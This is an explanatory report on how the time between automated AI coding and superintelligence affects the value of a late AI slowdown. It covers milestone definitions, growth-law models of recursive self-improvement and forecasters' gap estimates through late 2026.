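# How the length of the gap between automated coding and superintelligence changes the case for slowing AI down late

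## The milestones, the gap and the kinds of slowdown

Many plans for managing advanced AI include a deliberate slowdown, often late in development, after AI systems have taken over most AI research but before they become superintelligent (much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks). The hope is that researchers could use the extra time to test and correct those systems while people can still control them. How much the extra time is worth depends on how long it would take to get from automated research to superintelligence without a slowdown. Forecasters' estimates of this gap range from months to more than a decade.

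Take a company that has just automated its coding. It is ahead of its rivals and can afford six months of delay. If superintelligence is three months away, the delay triples the time left, from three months to nine. If superintelligence is five years away, the same delay turns 60 months into 66. On that arithmetic the delay matters far more in the first case. But a company with three months to go has very little time to notice where it stands and act on it, while a company with five years can wait and pick the six months in which a delay would help most. (These numbers, like those in the later worked examples, are illustrations with stated assumptions, not forecasts.)

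### Three milestones

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has published definitions of the main milestones, each with an operational test.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an automated coder (AC) roughly as an AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The same group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tests for this with a thought experiment in which the AI replaces every human coder at a present-day company. The AI qualifies if coding goes as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI, and if it uses no more than 5% of the company's compute (its computing power). The milestone covers only coding. Someone still has to choose which experiments to run and interpret the results, a skill the group calls research taste. A company can fully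 automate its AI research only when AI also matches the best human researcher at this skill.

A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. To qualify, it must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in today's United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. It need not do them all at once, since there may not be enough chips to run that many copies, but it must be able to do any 10% of them on half of the country's AI compute.

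Superintelligence (ASI) has to do the same 95% of jobs at a much higher level. The rule is that it must exceed the best human by twice the distance between the best human and the median professional. The group measures distance in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread in a population:

ASI − best human = 2 × (best human − median professional)

Suppose the best person in some profession is four standard deviations above the median, or roughly one person in 30,000. A superintelligence would then have to be eight standard deviations above that person, or twelve above the median. In a normal distribution, fewer than one person in 10³² would be that able, so the AI Futures Project imagines drawing unlimited people from parallel Earths. It also defines the median professional as the typical result of training everyone who sat the SAT, the American college entrance test, for the job. This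 definition is exact but hard to check, because no real group of people could be used for the comparison. The group calls its translation from research ability into general capability very rough, so a forecast date for superintelligence deserves less trust than one for the automated coder.

### The gap, and why takeoff figures often do not compare

The gap is the calendar time from the automated coder to superintelligence if nobody slows AI down on purpose. Takeoff is the transition from automated AI research to superintelligence, and it is called fast when the gap is short and slow when the gap is long.

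Forecasters have measured takeoff speed between different pairs of milestones, and the choice of pair can change the figure more than a real disagreement would. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) assumes that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. Given that assumption, its median dates are July 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, November 2027 for a superintelligent AI researcher and April 2028 for superintelligence. Takeoff in this forecast could therefore be said to last thirteen, nine or five months, depending on the starting milestone. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the host asked Lifland when "superhuman AI" would arrive, and he said the answer "changes depending on what milestone you're talking about".

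Milestones with similar names can also have different requirements. The superhuman coder of 2025 was a stricter milestone than the automated coder that has replaced it. It required a company to be able to use 5% of its compute to run thirty times as many AI agents as it had human researchers, with each agent doing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best coder. An automated coder only has to replace the human coding staff. It therefore comes earlier on the same path of progress, and a gap counted from it is longer. The end point can differ as well. In the group's August 2026 update, forecaster Brendan Halstead adjusted his takeoff estimate for the period from automated coder to TED-AI. Compared with someone else's estimate for the whole period to superintelligence, his would look like a faster takeoff merely because it ends at an earlier milestone.

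*Takeoff Forecast* also contains a median of 95 years for the last step, from superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, which can mislead because it is the time human researchers would need without AI help and without more training compute. The calendar figure is five months, because Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to speed up the work several hundredfold by then. Older forecasts can also mislead because until 2026 the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies holding AI back, and some of its forecasters assumed that they did not. Since August 2026 it has forecast on the condition that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. That is the right condition for measuring the gap, because a figure that already includes an expected slowdown can't be used to estimate what a slowdown would add.

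### Lead, and three ways to slow down

A company can slow down alone only if it has a lead, which is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project cited an analysis that put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. If a leader seven months ahead stops for five months and the follower keeps its pace, the lead shrinks to two months. The more hopeful of the two endings of *AI 2027* depends on a lead of this size. The company slows down and changes to a safer way of building AI, but with only a few months to test the result, it cannot be sure it has succeeded. Lifland told AXRP that the writers tried to write an ending that did not depend on solving the problem in two or three months, but had trouble making one realistic.

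The word "slowdown" covers at least three different policies. One is a fixed-length pause, which stops some or all development for a period agreed beforehand. It adds the same amount of time, such as the six months in the opening example, whether the gap is short or long. Its weakness is that the end date doesn't depend on how the safety work is going.

A cap on the pace of progress lets development continue, but more slowly. A government might impose one by limiting the compute that companies may use for AI development, a policy that the AI Futures Project can now simulate in its model. The time a cap adds depends on how long it runs. If a cap halves the pace for the entire gap, a three-month gap becomes six months, and a five-year gap becomes ten years. A cap that seems severe may therefore add very little time in a fast takeoff, while in a slow one companies and governments would have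 to hold back for a decade.

The remaining policy is a stop at a capability threshold, where development halts when AI reaches a stated level and resumes only when developers have met stated safety conditions. This ties the length of the delay to the safety problem, which neither a pause nor a cap does, but nobody can say in advance how long the stop will last. It also needs a threshold that people can recognise when they reach it. A test that takes a month uses up a third of a three-month gap, and experts may disagree about the result. The AI company Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress in its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In November 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic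 had not yet said whether it had, but its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised an answer "in the coming weeks" in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Public proposals often leave the choice between these policies open. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Such a mechanism could impose a cap or a pause, which would have very different effects if the gap lasted three months.

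Any of these policies can start early or late. An early slowdown starts well before AI research is automated, and a late one starts around or after the arrival of the automated coder but before superintelligence. The length of the gap most directly affects a late slowdown, because the gap is the only time one can happen.

### Five plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted the options by how much political will they need. With a halt added, and with slightly adapted definitions, they are:

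- Plan A: an international agreement to slow down, for which Greenblatt envisages about ten years.
- Plan B: a delay won by one government, if need be by hindering rivals, of one to three years.
- Plan C: a leading company spends its lead, two to nine months, on safety.
- Plan D: a race with little safety effort, in which a small team inside the company does what it can with limited compute.
- Plan S: an indefinite halt.

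Greenblatt's list has no Plan S. It has a Plan E instead, in which there is almost no dedicated safety effort at all.

### Where AI stood in November 2026

By Anthropic's own index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that "led" means the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. No area of the work was fully autonomous. The measurement has an obvious weakness, because Claude agents both chose the roughly 15,000 activities in the index and rated them, as Vlădescu (2026) describes in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași*. Claude also wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to a company filing reported by Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.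 Writing most of the code does not make Claude an automated coder, because engineers still direct and review the work, and the test is whether the company could do without them.

Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, estimated that AI had sped up progress at least 1.5 times. METR examined the company's data for eleven weeks between August and October and found that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports. METR very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up from AI alone of about 1.7 times. This central figure is less than a doubling,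 though the uncertainty easily allows for one. METR's estimate also falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

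The distance to the automated coder is easier to express in coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. METR's 1.9 is a different quantity, which describes how fast the models themselves improve. In the August 2026 update Daniel Kokotajlo put the uplift at about 2 and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to about 20. He expected the part above 1 to double every five months. At that constant rate it would grow from 1 to 19 in about 21 months, which points to the spring of 2028. METR's later result suggests that his starting figure may be low, at least for Anthropic, because experiments still take time to run, so research as a whole usually speeds up by less than coding does. On Kokotajlo's numbers a slowdown that began at the end of 2026 would still be an early one. Mowshowitz thinks there may be much less time. What he calls a naive extrapolation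 of METR's findings puts AI that fully improves itself possibly less than a year away.

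## What makes the gap short or long

Once AI does the research that improves AI, better systems do more research, which produces still better systems. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. The gap is short if AI's capacity for research grows faster than the research gets harder. If the difficulty grows faster, progress slows and the gap is longer, even with AI doing all the work.

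### The growth law

Economists describe this contest with an equation that they first used for technological progress in general. Applied to AI software, it is:

dS/dt = k E^a S^(1−b)

Here S is software efficiency, or how much a company gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and dS/dt is how fast it improves. E is research effort, and k sets the general pace. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps. At a = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. Below 1, it less than doubles the speed because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. At b = 0, a constant research staff could improve software by the same percentage every year, while at b = 1 that percentage halves whenever S doubles.

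While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does the research, E grows with S, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing E with S gives a growth rate of k S^(a−b), so each doubling of S takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if a/b exceeds 1.

The constant k affects the speed of progress but not whether it accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a similar model, in which more productive research speeds everything up without making the loop self-amplifying. Fast progress today is therefore not evidence that a/b exceeds 1. A company could also pass the threshold some time before anyone noticed progress accelerating.

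### Ten doublings

Suppose the first doubling takes three months and superintelligence is ten doublings away, roughly a thousandfold improvement in software. For simplicity, suppose also that AI does all the research from the start of the gap, although an automated coder does only the coding. The last column shows the results if superintelligence needs twenty doublings instead.

| Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Gap with ten doublings | Gap with twenty doublings |
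|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4 days | 10 months | 10 months |
| 0.9 | 5 weeks | 20 months | 26 months |
| 1.0 | 3 months | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 15 months | 78 months | 47 years |

A ratio of 0.7 and a ratio of 1.2 differ by only weeks over a single doubling, but over ten doublings the first gives a gap of ten months and the second a gap of six and a half years. When progress accelerates, most of the time passes in the early doublings. At a ratio of 0.7, the first three take up two thirds of the gap.

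Nobody knows how many doublings superintelligence would need. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 paper by Davidson and Houlden of the research group Forethought, quotes a guess by Greenblatt about a millionfold improvement, or twenty doublings. Such an improvement might turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million superintelligent researchers thinking 120 times as fast. This uncertainty hardly matters if doublings shorten quickly, because the second ten would then take about a week in total. If doublings don't shorten at all, the second ten would take another two and a half years.

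### Estimates of a/b

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated a/b in 2025 from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, which all imply acceleration. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculated how fast progress would become in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Averaged over the subfields, a is 1.40 and b is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they found that progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months. In the ten-doublings example, a ratio of 0.76 gives a gap of about 12 months.

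The uncertainty is large enough to overturn that result. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last is entirely above 1. If b stays at 1.01, values of a/b between 0.73 and 2.09 give gaps ranging from less than six months to almost seven years.

There are also reasons to doubt the central values. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a subfield, which misses progress that came from neighbouring fields. They measured how efficiently companies train AI, but the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on how efficiently it runs them. Compute grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to better ideas may have come from more chips. Chan and colleagues point out that this would make a/b too high for a period when compute grows slowly. But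 a/b could also be too low, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and treat better AI as if it were only more AI, when one brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, used a shortcut to get a lower figure. If progress is steady, a/b equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assumed that both triple every year, which makes the ratio 1 and corresponds to the 30-month gap in the table. Their measure of effort includes compute as well as people, which should make the ratio higher than if it counted only people. The two sets of estimates are therefore further apart than they look. The result also depends heavily on the assumed growth rates. One estimate in the paper's survey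 has efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would put a/b at about 2.1.

Forethought's researchers have relied on estimates of the same kind. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from the history of AI algorithms that the loop could overcome diminishing returns without any additional chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden then simulated how far and how fast such an explosion might go. They ran the model many times, varying four uncertain quantities: the initial speed-up from automating research, the ratio a/b, the distance to the limits of software, and the loss from having many researchers work at once. They estimated about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would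 compress more than ten years into one. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including the contribution of growing compute.

These probabilities come partly from Davidson and Houlden's own judgment, and they call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Their figure for the limits of software is especially speculative because it rests on interviews in which people guessed how far efficiency could rise above the human brain's. Davidson later accepted a reader's criticism that the simulation's range for this limit was much too narrow. A wider range would raise the model's probability of very dramatic accelerations.

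### Compute for experiments

Automated researchers need chips both to think and to run experiments. If a company has a thousand times as many researchers and the same chips, each researcher has a thousandth as much compute for experiments. This could be a severe limit, because experiments already use most of companies' research compute. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

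Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it also lets companies train bigger models with the compute they have. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to those models, they will need as much compute as before. In that case, Chan and colleagues conclude, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI may get better at this. But some ideas help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms improved 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year for the largest. If the best new ideas work only in ever larger models, a company with a fixed stock of chips will eventually be unable to use them.

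### Work that must happen in sequence

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that a company cannot always speed up research by adding researchers, as it can in the growth law. A factory cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many engineers it brings in, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they can build on it. Two teams that do the same research also discover no more than one team would. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide the work, avoid repeating it and combine their results.

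Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore adds a second limit to the model. Useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that people and machines know how to coordinate. Tools such as Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AIs share a project, raise the amount that can be coordinated. If these tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than effort but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

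Trammell does not estimate which of these is most likely, and says researchers have barely studied the question. AI might be much easier to coordinate than people, since copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share records directly. That could bring a large one-time gain, which might be enough during a short gap. He proposes to find out by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period and seeing when additional agents start to repeat work.

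### Retraining

Many improvements take effect only once a company has trained a new model, and large training runs can take three months or more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how this delay affects the growth law. When a/b exceeds 1, S reaches infinity at a definite date in the equation. In the ten-doublings example with a ratio of 0.7, that would happen after ten months. Ord shows that the infinity disappears if each trip around the loop takes any minimum amount of time, however large each improvement is, although progress can still accelerate enormously.

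A minimum training time can lengthen the gap considerably. If every doubling required a new training run of at least a month, the ten-month gap would become about 14 months. With a three-month minimum it would be 30 months, the same as if progress did not accelerate at all. But Ord distinguishes the time around the loop from the time to double, since one long training run could bring several doublings. Companies can also reduce the delay by improving an existing model without starting again, or by training more efficiently, which makes new runs shorter. Eth and Davidson judged such workarounds sufficient to make a runaway loop possible, although Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much they can reduce the delay.

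### Tasks AI still does badly

The slowest part of the work can hold back the rest. If 10% of research time goes on tasks that only people can do, research becomes only ten times as fast even if AI finishes everything else instantly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows how this could end an acceleration. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers, but AI also has to keep getting more capable so that the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking. If that share shrinks too slowly, people become the limit and growth slows. The acceleration also fails to last if AI gets more capable but not more efficient, because the company has a fixed number of AI researchers and the problems keep getting harder.

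Current systems still have obvious weaknesses. In a November 2026 test described in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models tried real tasks from the organisation's own work. None met its standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In research, AI may be taking the easiest gains first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that can save a lot of work on the low branches without reaching the high ones.

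METR tested something close to this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR estimated that a further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models then started from a heavily optimised version, each with up to $10,000 of compute. AI agents had made only small contributions so far, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. This evidence covers the harder end of one narrow problem and does not rule out large gains where people have done less work.

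AI might also speed up AI research without becoming superintelligent, because it could stay weak in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Software and mathematics give quick feedback on whether an answer is right, while biology often requires slow physical experiments. A company could therefore get through the first part of the gap quickly and then wait years for the data it needs to reach superintelligence.

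### More and better chips

All of this assumes a fixed stock of chips, but AI could improve the hardware as well. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops beyond software. In one, AI designs better chips. In the other, it also automates chip production and the rest of the supply chain. These loops would start more gradually than the software loop, but they could eventually become very fast, even if the software loop never took off. Trammell's objection also has less force here, because a second identical chip factory doubles the output of chips, even though a second identical research team may add no new discoveries.

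Factories and data centres take years to build, while a company can put better software to use almost at once, so hardware matters most when the gap is already long. Companies can also buy more existing chips without waiting for AI to design new ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. If this continues, and each doubling of compute counts as one of the ten doublings, a 30-month gap shrinks to 21 months, while a 10-month gap shrinks by only about a week. This calculation ignores the help that extra chips would give to research, which would shorten the long gap further.

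Growing revenue can keep compute purchases going. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI finds that this spending is quadrupling every year. Cunningham and colleagues also treat this as a feedback loop, because better AI brings in money for more compute, which makes better AI. The loop can run into limits if power, capital or growth in the wider economy cannot keep up.

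### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

The ratio a/b describes research after AI has taken it over. Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI already helps enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a doubling of effective compute has been worth about 4.5 points. Since they put a/b at 1, each doubling of software efficiency has to at least double research effort for progress to keep accelerating, which means each extra point on the index has to raise effort by about 15%.

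The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. Even this is probably too high, because it relies on self-reports and because people's work is only part of research.

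The conclusion is less secure than the distance between 9% and 15% suggests. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues expect recent points to be worth more than earlier ones. The 15% also depends on a/b being 1. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year while effort only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the reported 9% would already be enough to sustain the loop. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in *Economics of recursive self improvement*, describe the calibration as very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

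A later study, *TasteVal* (2026), compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts and suggests that the calculation also leaves out an important benefit. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI helps by doing more research work, but better taste also lets a company learn more from each experiment. *TasteVal* estimates that the gain from taste doubles with every 4.6 points on the index, close to the 4.5 points at which the loop would sustain itself. That gain would count in full only if AI directed every experiment and experiments took up the whole research budget. Still, when *TasteVal* puts its estimate into the AI Futures Model in place of a doubling about every eight points, the share of simulations in which better taste alone keeps shortening the doublings rises from 51% to 88%.

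## How long forecasters expect the gap to be

Recent median estimates of the gap run from one to five years, with uncertainty ranges stretching from a few months to several decades. Few people have published such forecasts, and most of the ones that start at automated coding come from the AI Futures Project. Its figures have changed a good deal since 2025. Until late 2026, this was mainly because the group improved its modelling, since nobody has yet seen a takeoff to measure.

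### Estimates since 2023

In 2023 Davidson guessed that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do almost any cognitive task a person can. The guess is now mostly of historical interest, and it covers only the last part of the gap.

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland started from an earlier point, the superhuman coder, and still expected superintelligence in about a year. They estimated how long each step would take people working without AI, and how much AI would speed up the work. They put the speedup at 5 times at the start, 25 times with a superhuman AI researcher, 250 times with a superintelligent one and 2,000 times at superintelligence. Their 80% interval for the whole takeoff ran from three months to more than 70 years. Their median for the first step, to a superhuman AI researcher, was 0.3 years,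 while the forecasting firm FutureSearch, which pooled four forecasts, got 0.55 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a warning that their forecast relied substantially on intuition.

The AI Futures Model replaced this method in December 2025. With Lifland's settings, the median time from automated coder to superintelligence was about five years, with a 26% chance of less than one year and a 43% chance of less than three. The increase came mainly from a more cautious estimate of how quickly AI gets better at directing research, and partly from the earlier starting point.

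Lifland himself expects a shorter gap. He told AXRP that his median was two years and his 80th percentile about ten, perhaps a bit more. AXRP published the interview in August 2026 but recorded it earlier, probably early that year. In it, Lifland mentions Claude Opus 4.6 as a recent release and gives Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder as 2029, which the AI Futures Project moved to mid-2028 in its April update.

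His main reason for forecasting a shorter gap than the model's is that the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Better hardware matters most in a slow takeoff, so in December he raised the chance of a gap under three years from 43% to 60%, but the chance of a gap under one year only from 26% to 30%.

Forecasters can also compare real progress with the *AI 2027* scenario, in which the whole takeoff happens during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later revised the pace to about 75%, which would shorten takeoff to 16 months. But progress made while people still do most of the research is weak evidence about the pace once AI does most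 of it.

In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cited a new toy model by Davidson. It reaches superintelligence in around a year if software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating. That year starts in November 2026, so the gap itself would have to be shorter. Some forecasters expect no takeoff of this kind. One is the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam. The evidence does not point to a sudden explosion any time soon, according to Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*

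| Forecaster | Date | From | To | Median or central figure | Range or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2023 | AGI | Superintelligence | Under 1 year | – |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About 1 year | 80% interval: 3 months to over 70 years |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's settings | December 2025 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | About 5 years | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 years |
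| Lifland and Kokotajlo, from the pace of *AI 2027* | February 2026 | Full coding automation | Superintelligence | About 1.5 years | If progress stays at 65% of the scenario's pace |
| Lifland, own judgment | Early 2026 | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 2 years | 80th percentile: about 10 years |
| Lifland, own judgment | Early 2026 | Automated coder | TED-AI | About 1.25 years | – |
| Halstead, adjusting the AI Futures Model | August 2026 | Automated coder | TED-AI | – | Random cap on long takeoffs, six-month floor in a quarter of runs |
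| Naam | September 2026 | Present AI | Superintelligence | No sudden takeoff soon | – |
| Davidson's toy model | November 2026 | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 year | If software alone keeps progress accelerating |

### How the AI Futures Model gets to superintelligence

An automated coder may still lack research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The AI Futures Model treats research effort as the product of two things:

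research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is the rate at which a company can carry out experiments with its coders and chips. Research effort raises software efficiency, with diminishing returns as in the growth law. Better software in turn raises effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

As effective compute grows, AI gets better at research taste, and the loop starts again.

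Once AI has automated coding, further progress depends less on coding and more on research taste, because chips still limit the number of experiments. In Lifland's August 2026 settings, a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher does, so improving an AI's taste from median to top helps a company as much as quadrupling its experiments. An AI that matches the best human at both taste and coding is a superhuman AI researcher. The same loop then continues to superintelligence, with taste that no person can match.

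Whether the loop speeds up depends on m, the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and b, the exponent from the growth law that measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If m is larger than b, better taste is enough to make each doubling shorter than the last. If b is 1 and training compute is fixed, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before when m is 1.2, and 15% more when m is 0.8.

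In the median case with Lifland's December settings, m was too small for improvements in taste alone to sustain acceleration. If only taste had improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would have taken 20% longer than the last. Taste alone was enough in 38% of runs. Many of the other runs still reached superintelligence fairly quickly, because the company kept adding chips and its coding AI kept improving.

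The weak point in these forecasts is the research taste slope, the model's term for how fast AI's research taste improves. A higher slope means a shorter gap, all else equal. The forecasters had no direct measurements of it in December, so they looked at how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other skills. In August Lifland raised his median for the slope from 2.1 to 2.3, Halstead chose 2.69, and Kokotajlo kept his estimate of 3. An evaluation by P-Zero Research influenced Lifland and Halstead. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, though only on tasks with answers the evaluators could check.

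The forecast start of the gap has been just as sensitive to a single parameter. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, and criticises the larger model for depending too much on the one that controls whether the length of coding task AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. Changing that parameter could move the forecast date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to date the automated coder, from coding uplift and from company revenue, and gave most weight to uplift. This makes the starting date less dependent on the disputed parameter, but how fast taste will improve afterwards remains uncertain.

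### Retraining and adjustments by hand

Before August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model assumed that better software made a company's AI more capable without any delay for retraining. The group then began to simulate the leading AI's training run, so that improvements that need retraining count only after the company has trained an AI with them. It first needed this for its work on Plan A, an international slowdown. The change made takeoff somewhat slower in its forecasts and very fast takeoffs less likely.

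All three forecasters then adjusted the results by hand. Lifland and Kokotajlo made takeoff faster than in the model. For the period from automated coder to TED-AI, Halstead adjusted the short and long ends of his distribution separately. He thought automated chip research would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, so he gave each run a maximum length drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, all equally likely.

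A run in which the model produces a seven-year takeoff has a one-in-four chance of being shortened to two years, a one-in-four chance of being shortened to five, and an even chance of staying at seven. Across all runs, this halves the probability of a takeoff longer than five years and cuts the probability of one longer than ten years to a quarter of what it was.

He also suspected that the model leaves out some steps in real research that must happen in order. So in a randomly chosen quarter of runs, he raised any takeoff shorter than six months to six months. His forecast still includes very fast takeoffs because the other runs had no minimum.

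Halstead's last adjustment was to lower the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, which he thought overconfident, to 60%. He then gave more weight to the runs in which it arrives late. In the model, late arrival and slow takeoff tend to go together, so this probably lengthens his takeoff estimate indirectly. Kokotajlo had questioned that link in December, arguing that if coding automation comes late, companies may have built up so many chips by then that takeoff is extremely fast.

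Such judgments can matter as much as the equations. In early 2026 Lifland's median was two years, less than half of what the model had produced with his own settings. The round numbers in Halstead's cap are also judgment calls, and different limits would give a different distribution.

### Why subtracting median dates gives the wrong gap

Lifland's median forecast was about 1.25 years from the automated coder to TED-AI and two years from the automated coder to superintelligence. These intervals are shorter than the three and four years between the median dates he gave in the AXRP interview, which were about 2032 for the automated coder, 2035 for TED-AI and 2036 for superintelligence.

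Both sets of figures can be right. In forecasts like these, an automated coder could arrive decades later than the median date but not decades earlier, and the time from automated coder to superintelligence is skewed in the same way. When a forecaster adds the two periods together, the possible long delays in either one make the median of the total later than the sum of the two medians.

For example, suppose the automated coder is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2032 or 2050. The gap is equally likely to last one, two or ten years, whatever the arrival date. There are nine possible dates for superintelligence:

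| Automated coder arrives | Gap of 1 year | Gap of 2 years | Gap of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2038 |
| 2032 | 2033 | 2034 | 2042 |
| 2050 | 2051 | 2052 | 2060 |

The median of the nine dates for superintelligence is 2038. That is six years after the median date for the automated coder, although the median gap is two years.

The error from subtracting dates depends on how long the forecasts' tails are. The tails vary greatly among the August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030, with a 10th percentile of June 2027 and a 90th percentile of October 2070. Halstead's median was January 2029, with a 90th percentile of January 2050. Kokotajlo's forecast had a much shorter tail, with a median of November 2027 and a 90th percentile of April 2030. Subtracting dates is therefore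 likely to mislead most with Lifland's forecast.

The 2025 takeoff forecast doesn't have this problem because Kokotajlo and Lifland fixed the superhuman coder's arrival at March 2027, so the uncertainty in every later date comes only from takeoff. In the other cases, the safe method is to calculate the gap within each simulated future and take the median of those gaps.

### Forecasts of development at full speed

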